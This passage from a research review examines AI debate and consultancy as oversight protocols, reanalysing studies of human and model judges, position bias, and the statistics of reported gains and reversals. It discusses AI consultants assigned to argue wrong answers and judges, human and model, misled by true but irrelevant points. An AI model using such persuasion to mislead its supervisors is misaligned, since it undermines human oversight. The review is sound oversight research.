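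| Protocol | General belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 2 | 6 |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 2 | 13 |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Assigned consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 11 | 10 |
| Assigned consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 7 | 6 |
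| Assigned consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028). Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but almost as many for the worse as for the better, so average accuracy hardly changed. Even so, people's average confidence rose by 16 points after consultancy, compared with 10 points after debate.

Only 38 of the 92 people who judged debates started with the right answer, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of their gain could be a return towards chance. But if all 92 had guessed again, about 19 of those 38 would have switched to the wrong answer, and only 4 did, so guessing doesn't explain the pattern of changes. Still, their final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so they were not clearly better than chance even after the debate.

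Two of the other experiments began with the same kind of debate, before the judges discussed it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people in the other, but neither rise was statistically significant alone. When all three groups are pooled, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among 324 people. That gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the main comparison.

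Discussing the debate in a small group made people more confident but no more accurate. The researchers also sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and took majority votes, which were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges' votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Consultancy did worse on more divisive questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged 121 claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o cited reference sources in their arguments, and the judges could ask questions.

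Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and sceptics and people with mainstream views each gained 7 points. Across 448 consultancies, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics became more accurate with a consultant, rising from 59.3% to 64.3%, but people with mainstream views became less accurate, dropping from 63.4% to 56.0%.

That fall is the clearest case in these studies of people doing worse with AI help than alone, but it isn't certain. In 227 consultancies, people with mainstream views abandoned 52 right answers and corrected 35 wrong ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large somewhat less than one time in ten, and more often once we account for each person judging several claims.

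### An adviser that is right three times out of four

A consultant that is wrong half the time is unusually unreliable. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead used a model that was right on 75% of questions and told people that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The two-option questions came from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

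In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Some also knew they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful.

People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the chat, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, with 73% right against 69% without them. It did help people when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The bonus had no detectable effect.

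The second study gave people a better chance of catching the model's mistakes. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

The research questions didn't help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. In the first of two waves, freelancers with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers started paying an extra $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed the research questions for the items GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of these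 questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group is small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but its results give no sign that GPT-4's answers added anything to 20 minutes of searching.

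These findings also cast some doubt on an earlier success for AI assistance. The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed chat logs from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better on exam questions with a model's help than either the participants or the model did alone. Participants who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model can do better together this way without anyone checking the model's reasoning, but only as long as the person knows things the model doesn't. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, since harder questions would lead to longer chats and more mistakes.

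### Models that judged the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight model judges. They presented each debate twice, swapping the order of the debaters the second time. The *p*-values below are adjusted for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
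| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.20% | 58.60% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.40% | 62.80% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.30% | 47.50% | below 0.01 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The claim in the paper's title, that weaker models do not correct themselves through debate, is therefore a little too broad. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.38% to 76.56% (*p* = 0.041), so debate was not especially bad for it.

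The models already knew most of the answers, which left few mistakes to correct. To get around this, the researchers repeated the experiment with instructions that told each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief about the topic. This produced large shifts that the averages hide. With the true belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 86.36% to 99.49% after the debate. With the false belief, it fell from 16.67% to 5.56%. Each belief applied to half of the judgments, so the average change was

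0.5 × (+13.13) + 0.5 × (−11.11) = +1.01 points.

The debates pushed the judge further towards whichever belief it started with. These shifts nearly cancelled out in the average, which was 51.5% before the debates and 52.5% after. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted the same way, up 2 points with the true belief and down 5 with the false one, but neither change was significant.

Not every model did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.54% to 20.20% when it started with the false belief. Debate also helped both groups of people. The models' shifts towards the starting belief may also be due more to their instructions than to the belief. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions might seem contradictory to a model. One debater always argued from the judge's assigned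 belief, which could have reminded the judge of its assigned role.

### Following an adviser who is often wrong

Accepting advice is sensible when the adviser is more accurate than the judge. A person who is right 55% of the time gains 20 points by always accepting the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time. It does harm when the adviser is less accurate, and assigned consultancy guarantees this for every judge who would score above 50% alone. If a judge with unaided accuracy *a* adopts the consultant's answer on a share *d* of questions, whatever that answer is, its accuracy becomes

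(1 − *d*)*a* + 0.5*d*,

which lies closer to 50% the larger *d* is.

The results of Rahman and colleagues fit this well. When the consultant argued against their answer, people with mainstream views gave up right answers in 46 of 76 cases (61%) and wrong answers in 31 of 40 (78%). Sceptics gave up wrong answers about as often, in 31 of 43 cases (72%), but gave up right answers in only 25 of 64 (39%). They may have trusted an AI adviser less, although we can't confirm this from the study.

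A second debater reduced the harm. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Model judges followed consultants too. When Carro and colleagues assigned Claude Sonnet 4 the true belief, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% after consultancy; when they assigned it the false belief, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. Both scores moved towards 50%, as expected if the judge sometimes adopts the consultant's answer whether or not it is correct.

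Models also deferred to each other. In one experiment, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, with two holding one belief and the third holding the other. When they had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and didn't have to reach a consensus, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Two judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues had a related habit of seldom checking the critic. This did little damage there because the critics were about as accurate as the judges, but it could do much more with a dishonest or less accurate critic.

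### More right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct

A judge with a high unaided score can lose accuracy even if debate corrects its mistakes more often than it overturns its right answers. Let *a* again be the judge's accuracy before the debate. If the judge corrects a share *g* of its wrong answers and gives up a share *l* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*g* − *al*.

Debate therefore helps only if *a* is below *g*/(*g* + *l*). The counts that Carro and colleagues report give a rough estimate of this break-even point. The figures for people combine the three debate experiments.

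| Judge | Accuracy before | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 48% | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 97% |

People gave up right answers more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did, yet debate helped people and not Claude. One reason is that people started with many more wrong answers to correct. If they had started at 85% accuracy and changed their minds at the same rates, they would have lost about 8 points. This is only an illustration, because people who knew the topics that well would probably change their minds at different rates. Still, differences in starting accuracy may explain much of the contrast between people who gain from debate and models that don't.

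GPT-5.2 had almost the same unaided score as Claude Sonnet 4, but it improved with AI help because it almost never abandoned a right answer. A high unaided score therefore makes harm more likely, but the judge must also be fairly easy to persuade to abandon right answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's losses in the nine-task study could have the same cause, since it too was a capable judge and could often answer the questions alone.

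### True points that don't settle the question

The most direct evidence for this kind of mistake comes from the experiment on invented continents, where the smaller judge model often sided with a debater because of a true but irrelevant statement.

The second study by Recchia and colleagues suggests that people do something similar. After researching online, freelancers were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers think that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not the claim mattered. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain several accurate statements about the law, and a non-expert who looks these up will find they are correct.

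The freelancers' written explanations fit this account. Several took the absence of contradiction as proof, including one who reported finding nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another, who hadn't understood the question well enough to decide, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This freelancer simply deferred to the AI, so the rise in confidence probably has more than one cause. The researchers chose these comments as clear examples and don't report how common each kind of reasoning was.

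The research did not make people less accurate overall, because the model was right on most questions and their confidence rose more in its right answers than in its wrong ones. But a supervisor who has spent 20 minutes checking a wrong answer may trust it more than a supervisor who hasn't checked it.

### Judges who can't follow the argument

A judge who can't tell which argument is better may decide based on something irrelevant, such as who speaks first. Carro and colleagues found that speaking order strongly affected the smallest models. Without any assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the debater with the correct answer came first and 42.4% when that debater came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. In a related test with assigned beliefs, order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

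Swapping the order of the debaters makes the test fair to both, but a judge biased toward one position still loses accuracy. A judge that always sided with the first debater would score 50%, even if it answered every question correctly alone. Bias toward the first debater explains most of Llama's loss, because Llama scored above its unaided 74.4% when the correct side spoke first. Gemma did worse than alone in both orders, so something else must also have lowered its accuracy. Gemma 7B's losses in the nine-task study could have a similar cause.

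There is less evidence of this problem in people. The debates they read were short, with at most 100 words per turn, and the questions needed factual knowledge more than long chains of reasoning. People might also lose track of a long technical debate, but none of these studies tested that.

### Whether models can stand in for people

Model judges may predict people's results well enough to be used for choosing between two protocols. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, people were right 70.1% of the time after debates about COVID-19, GPT-4o 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. All three did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues had also found the same ranking of protocols for people and models, on stories that neither could see.

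Despite the similar averages, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge of the same debate only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. After consultancy, GPT-4o and the human judge agreed 52.2% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Giving GPT-4o a participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs raised its agreement with people to 64.7% after consultancy, but made no real difference after debate. These details also raised its accuracy after debate to as much as 78.5%, well above that of the people it was imitating. Rahman and colleagues regard this as promising for automated supervision, but the higher accuracy also makes these models poor predictors of how often people would be fooled.

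How closely models match people depends on the task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of questions, the best model judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92. On another, where people often disagreed, the model reached 0.62 and people 0.56. The more accurate models changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers was swapped, but still sometimes changed them.

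A model can also differ from people by being more correct. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. It followed precedent more strictly than the judges, and its decisions looked more like students' decisions than judges'.

For debate, the most important difference between model and human judges is probably what they know beforehand. Without assigned beliefs, the larger models in the study by Carro and colleagues started at 84% to 93%, and people started near 50%. When the questions are about facts that models learned in training, the experiment therefore tests whether a debate can mislead a model that knows the answer, while people have the harder task of learning the answer from the debate. Using stories that neither has read makes the comparison fairer.

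Confidence also predicts accuracy differently in people and models. Keeping only the verdicts in which people reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised their accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left only 28% of the verdicts. When Claude Sonnet 4 held an assigned false belief, it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A supervisor could use human confidence to choose which verdicts to recheck, but the same rule would backfire with a model that had started from a false belief.

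None of this matters if the judge in practice will be a model. Developers who train models on a weaker model's verdicts need to know how that judge behaves, and the results showing that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-4B judged worse with help than alone are direct evidence for them. The results for people matter most where a person makes the final decision.

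## How firm the reported reversals are statistically

In many of the results so far, debate gives a significant gain on one kind of task and no significant gain on another. That pattern alone doesn't show that debate's benefit depends on the task. Showing that requires a direct test of the difference between the two gains, which researchers often leave out.

### Comparing two gains

These are invented accuracies for one judge. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

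| Task type | Debate | Direct questioning | Gain from debate | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hidden passage | 68% | 60% | +8 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Closed | 75% | 72% | +3 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 5 | 4.2 | 0.24 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant on the first task type but not on the second. However, the two gains differ by only 5 points, with a standard error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2, so chance could easily explain the difference.

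*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives this rule for any two independent estimates and applies it to trials of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy significantly reduced fractures in women under 60 (*p* = 0.03) and not in older women (*p* = 0.22), but the two effects did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.2). In 2006, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern wrote about the mistake of skipping this test. Gelman's blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* gives a simple example of two effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10.

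The mistake remains common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated a significant result in only one sex as evidence of a difference. Only 48 of the 200 papers had proper evidence for the claim.

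If debate in the invented example had lost by 3 points on closed questions, the gains would differ by 11 points, which is significant (*p* = 0.01). This would show that debate's benefit depends on the task, but it wouldn't establish a sign reversal, because a loss of 3 points with a standard error of 3 could be due to chance.

### How many questions a test needs

When a judge answers the same questions under two protocols, only the questions on which exactly one protocol leads to the right answer can separate them. Let *s* be the share of such questions and Δ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the 5% level, the number of questions must be about

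*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s* / Δ².

This is a simplified version of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models. The table assumes that the two protocols disagree on 20% of questions. The last column is for comparing debate's gain between two task types, each with the stated number of questions.

| Questions | Detectable difference between two protocols | Detectable difference between two gains |
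|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 128 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 640 | 5 points | 7 points |
| About 1,700 | 3 points | 4 points |

The 20% disagreement rate is an assumption made for convenience. With 128 questions, the smallest detectable difference would be about 8 points if the protocols disagreed on 10% of questions and about 16 points if they disagreed on 40%.

Running each debate several times also helps, because it averages out the randomness in what the models write. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Lowering a model's sampling temperature also makes its answers less random, but it is not a safe substitute because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

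The number of questions needed also depends on how the gain changes between task types. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes effects that reverse, disappear or shrink. Suppose an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting debate's gain on hidden-passage tasks and uses the same number of closed questions. If the gain disappears on closed questions, the experiment has a 51% chance of detecting that change, according to the statistics blog Data Colada. If the gain shrinks by 70%, the experiment needs four times as many questions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

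A full reversal is easier to detect. If debate loses as much on closed questions as it gains on the others, the test of the difference has about a 98% chance of giving a significant result. But the gain and the loss each have an 80% chance of being significant, so the chance that both are is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

The difference in gain between the two task types has twice the standard error of the average gain over both. If the difference is also half as large as the average, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 16 times as many questions, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains.

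Showing that an advantage has disappeared takes even more data than finding one. Researchers would need about 1,900 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two protocols are within 3 points of each other, even if the protocols were exactly equal.

### Which results of the nine-task study hold up

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used 384 hidden-passage questions and 640 closed ones. They compared protocols question by question, which is more sensitive than comparing overall averages. If protocols gave different results on 20% of questions, the study could detect a difference of about 8 points between debate's gains on the two task types. But it only reports significance tests between protocols within a task type, and doesn't test whether debate's gain differs between types.

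The ranking of debate and direct questioning reversed for only one judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, which did better with debate on hidden-passage tasks and worse with it on closed questions. GPT-3.5 gained from debate on both task types, and Gemma 7B gained on neither. If both of Gemini's results are significant by themselves, the difference between them must be too. But Gemini was the only judge no weaker than the debaters, so its reversal provides little evidence about oversight.

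Gemini Pro 1.0 gained on hidden-passage tasks and showed no significant difference on closed questions (*p* = 0.1). A further test is needed to show that these two results differ from each other, and it would probably find that they do. Khan and colleagues found a gain of 28 points for their model judge on hidden stories, and even half that gain would clearly exceed the few points that *p* = 0.1 implies for closed questions.

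**Debate's only significant gain on closed questions is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.** Comparing every pair of protocols for every judge and task type takes 39 tests. Even if no protocol were better than any other, about two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Holm correction therefore requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/39, the next smallest to be below 0.05/38, and so on until one fails.

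Even if we count only the four comparisons of debate with direct questioning on closed questions, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, in order from the smallest *p*-value to the largest. GPT-3.5's *p*-value of 0.037 is smaller than Gemini Pro 1.0's, so it is not the largest of the four. Its limit is therefore at most 0.025, which it exceeds.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 also differ less than their *p*-values suggest. With 20% disagreement, a *p*-value of 0.037 corresponds to a difference of about 3.7 points, and 0.1 to about 2.9. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that identical experiments can easily produce *p*-values as far apart as 0.005 and 0.2 by chance. Kenton and colleagues' cautious summary, that debate brought these judges a small benefit or none, fits the data better than the claim that the two judges differ.

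The losses of Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 on closed questions would remain significant after the same correction if each was at least about 4.5 points, again assuming 20% disagreement. Smaller losses could be significant only without the correction.

Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy is much firmer, because debate led on all nine tasks. If the two protocols were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 512.

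For images, there is too little evidence to conclude how debate compares with direct questioning. A true difference of 6 points would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time with a single set of questions.

### A few tasks standing for a whole type

Kenton and colleagues correctly averaged the two presentations of each question before calculating their error bars. They then treated all the questions of one type as if they were independent draws from a single population. The closed questions, however, come from only five sets, and debate may help on some sets and not others.

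Pooling the questions is reasonable for a claim about those five sets, but a claim about closed questions in general is less certain because another researcher might have chosen different sets. If debate's true gain varies between sets with a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of the average gain, with 640 questions and 20% disagreement, rises from 1.8 points to 3.2. A gain of 3.7 points would then be only slightly more than one standard error.

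There is little evidence about task types when the tasks are counted instead of the questions. With three hidden-passage tasks and five closed ones, there are 56 ways to choose three tasks out of eight. Even if debate helped more on every hidden-passage task than on any closed one, the two-sided *p*-value could not fall below 2/56 = 0.036. If debate helped more on just one closed task than on just one hidden-passage task, the *p*-value would rise to 0.07. Adding questions from the same sets wouldn't lower the minimum.

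Questions about the same text cause a similar problem. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions having similar results. These were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading benchmark, but only 10% larger on another. Debate experiments on QuALITY can have several questions per story, and experiments with human judges often have many judgments per question. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments on only 47 questions, which provide much less information than judgments on 953 different questions would.

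### Judges who favour one position

Khan and colleagues recommended showing the judge each question twice, swapping the order of the answers and debaters. Kenton and colleagues report, citing a private communication, that when Khan and colleagues used only one order, they always put the correct answer first. This would inflate the score of a judge who favours the first answer. Carro and colleagues tested a small Llama model that strongly favoured the first speaker, and using only that order would have overstated its average accuracy by about 20 points.

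Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy but slightly reduced its variance. They conclude that a random order is enough, and it takes half as much compute.

Randomising the order of the answers keeps position bias from favouring either answer, but the bias can still lower accuracy more under one protocol than another. The same study found that judges often favoured one position more strongly in debates than under other protocols, so this bias may explain some of debate's poor results on closed questions. Researchers could check this by comparing how often each judge changes its verdict under each protocol when the order changes.

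### When there is little room to improve

A judge who does well alone has few wrong answers to correct, so debate may appear to help less on an easy task even if its effect on the judge is the same as on a hard task.

Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on one task. The odds of a correct verdict rise from 1:1 to 7:3, a factor of 2.33. If debate multiplies the odds by the same factor on a task where the judge already scores 90%, accuracy rises to only 95.5%. The same proportional change in odds therefore produces a gain of 20 percentage points on the first task and 5.5 on the second.

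Points are the better measure for a supervisor who wants to know how many verdicts will be wrong. Whether debate appears to work differently on the two tasks depends on whether its effect is measured in points or odds, and an advantage that disappears may be partly a ceiling effect. The choice of scale can't cause a sign reversal, because a loss in points is also a loss in odds.

### A gain that changed with the judge's instructions

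Elasky and colleagues handled several of these issues better. They compared protocols on the same problems and estimated uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the problems and recalculates the difference between protocols.

| Pairing | Task | Debate's gain over open consultancy, in macro-F1 points | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 | below 0.001 |
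| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 | below 0.001 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 | 0.003 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 | 0.93 |

The three large gains remain significant after a Holm correction for these five tests. The paper contains about 30 such comparisons, and the researchers did not correct across all of them. The strictest method, dividing 0.05 by 30, would require a p-value below about 0.0017. The larger Qwen pairing and the Gemini pairing would still pass, but the Opus pairing would not.

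The larger Qwen pairing gained 12.6 points more from debate than the gpt-oss pairing did on the same code problems. The intervals imply a standard error of about 2.2 for that difference, so it is far too large to be due to chance.

The evidence that logic suits debate better than code does is much weaker. With two logic pairings and three code pairings, there are only ten ways to assign the labels, so even if both logic gains had clearly exceeded every code gain, that ordering would have had a 1 in 10 chance of arising at random.

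The interval for the larger Qwen result comes from a bootstrap over problems with the judge's instructions held fixed, so it leaves out the main uncertainty, which is how much the result depends on the wording of those instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, well below the lower end of the interval around the first estimate. Chance in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the drop, which is about 2.8 standard errors even if we treat the two estimates as independent.

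Researchers could write several reasonable sets of instructions for each protocol, run them all, and report how much the gain varies. Two versions are too few to estimate that variation well, but the 6.7-point change between them is larger than the effect that GPT-3.5's *p*-value implies in the nine-task study. A difference of 3 or 4 points between protocols, measured with one set of instructions, is therefore weak evidence even when it is statistically significant.

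The conclusion about the gpt-oss pairing was more stable. Its gain went from +1.4 to −1.6 points under the simpler instructions, and neither figure was statistically significant. The larger Qwen pairing still gained about 9 points more than the gpt-oss pairing, a difference of over four standard errors.

### A replication with 40 questions

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran Khan and colleagues' experiment with their published code. GPT-4 Turbo played every role and wrote one draft per turn, so there was no selection for more persuasive arguments. The run took about four hours and cost around $60.

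| Protocol | Correct verdicts out of 40 |
|---|---:|
| Direct questioning | 16 |
| Consultancy, consultant assigned the correct answer | 39 |
| Consultancy, consultant assigned the wrong answer | 13 |
| Debate | 33 |
| Debate with questions from the judge | 30 |
| Full-access questioning | 34 |

Debate leads direct questioning by 42.5 points on the same 40 questions. The standard error is about 10 points even if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so 40 questions are enough to confirm an effect this large.

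The lead over assigned consultancy is less certain, and smaller than the write-up suggests. Fleming gives consultancy an average of 57.5%, but the two assignments together produced 52 correct verdicts out of 80, which is 65%. Debate's lead is therefore 17.5 points instead of 25, with a margin of error of about 14.

The drop from 33 to 30 correct verdicts is too small to support Fleming's further inference that a judge's questions may help only when the debaters are more persuasive. The near-tie between debate and full-access questioning also doesn't show that debate is as good as reading the story, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 16 points.

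The replication used the same code and question source as the original, so it mainly shows that the large gain on QuALITY is repeatable and doesn't depend on choosing the most persuasive drafts. It had no closed questions, so it doesn't test whether that gain disappears when the judge sees everything.

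## When a transcript can tell the judge something new

Debate raised accuracy most when it gave judges quotations from a text they couldn't see. Information theory implies that a transcript can improve an ideal judge's answers only if it contains information about the correct answer that the judge doesn't already have. Real judges fall short of this ideal because they can give an argument too much weight or fail to work out what follows from facts they can see.

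### The condition

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, write the condition in this form:

I(*Y*; *M* | *X*) > 0.

Here *Y* is the correct answer, *M* is the transcript, and *X* is everything the judge has before reading it, including the question, the answer options and the judge's own knowledge. The letter I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given". Written out,

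I(*Y*; *M* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *M*),

where H, the entropy, measures the uncertainty that remains. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the judge can be certain.

A hidden-passage debate meets this condition easily, because *X* doesn't include the passage. A closed question can meet it too if the judge lacks relevant facts. In Carro and colleagues' debates about supersonic aircraft, the judges could see everything the debaters had been given, but few knew the history of aviation. Some of them read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the rise was far from significant (*p* = 1.0).

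Meeting the condition improves accuracy only if the transcript sometimes changes the judge's verdict. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of an answer, and the transcript raises their confidence to 95% two thirds of the time and lowers it to 80% otherwise. The transcript carries information, but the judge picks the same answer every time and is still right 90% of the time.

### How far a quotation should move the judge

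In the lighthouse example, the judge must decide whether the keeper ran out of oil (A) or wanted the supply ship to turn back (B). The judge starts at 50% for each, then reads a verified quotation in which the keeper taps a full oil tank. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of B against A:

odds after = odds before × P(quotation appears if B is correct) / P(quotation appears if A is correct).

If the quotation is four times as likely to appear when B is correct, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, and the judge should be 80% sure of B. If every debate contained one quotation of this strength, pointing to the right answer four times out of five, the judge's uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.72, so the transcript would carry 0.28 bits of information about the answer.

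A judge who had already read that line and taken it into account would stay at 80% after seeing it again, because the line is now part of *X* and the ratio is 1. A judge who mistakenly counted it twice would reach odds of 16:1, or 94%. This mistake is a practical risk because model debaters often repeat quotations.

The ratio also depends on who chose the quotation. Suppose a consultant assigned to defend B can find a line that seems to support it in 90% of stories where B is correct and in 60% of those where it isn't. Such a line then multiplies the odds that B is correct by only 1.5, so a judge who started at 50% should move to 60%. In a debate, the judge also sees the best line for A, which helps the judge distinguish stories that support B from stories that merely contain a suggestive sentence.

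### Why help can hurt a real judge but not an ideal one

An ideal judge, who weighs all evidence by Bayes' rule, never loses accuracy on average by reading a transcript. This judge ignores a worthless transcript and changes the verdict only when the other answer has become more likely. For example, a judge choosing between A and B might start 60% sure of B, and the transcript might raise this to 90% half the time and lower it to 30% the other half. At 90% the judge keeps B and is right 90% of the time, and at 30% the judge switches to A and is right 70% of the time, so average accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. An ideal judge can still be misled on a particular question, because even good evidence sometimes favors the wrong answer.

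Real judges can lose accuracy on average by giving arguments the wrong weight. Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time and knows it, which puts the odds on the judge's own answer at 85:15, or about 5.7 to 1. The judge then reads arguments that favour a random side and treats them as 6-to-1 evidence. When the arguments oppose the judge's answer, the judge switches, because 6 is more than 5.7. The verdict therefore always follows the arguments, and accuracy drops to 50%. If the judge had treated them as 5-to-1 evidence, the verdict would never have changed and accuracy would have stayed at 85%.

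The drop is less sudden when the judge is surer of some answers than others. If the judge is 95% sure on half the questions and 75% sure on the rest, the same mistake overturns only the less certain answers, and accuracy falls to 72.5%. This kind of misplaced weight could explain many of the cases where people and models judged worse with help than alone.

There is direct evidence that model judges misuse transcripts. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate three times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, removing roughly a fifth of the errors. Rereading a transcript adds no information about the answer, so single verdicts must have left some of the transcript's information unused. The same model was also more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. An ideal judge could have ignored the arguments, so the model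 must have given them too much weight, unless the quotations were worse when debaters could also argue.

### Facts the judge lacks and reasoning the judge can't do

For some closed questions, a transcript can't add any information in the usual sense. Whether 8,051 is a prime number, for example, is settled by the question itself, so H(*Y* | *X*) is already 0. But a judge who can't factor the number in their head may still put the probability that it's prime at 50%. If a debater writes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, the judge can check this with one multiplication and be certain that it isn't.

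The puzzle arises because Claude Shannon's definition of mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that under this definition no deterministic process can increase information, even though mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms and the program AlphaZero became superhuman at board games from little more than their rules. They argue that the information in an object depends on the observer's computing resources.

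*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a measure that fits limited judges. It replaces the ideal observer with a chosen family of predictors, V, and asks how well the best predictor in that family can do. Applied to debate, the condition becomes

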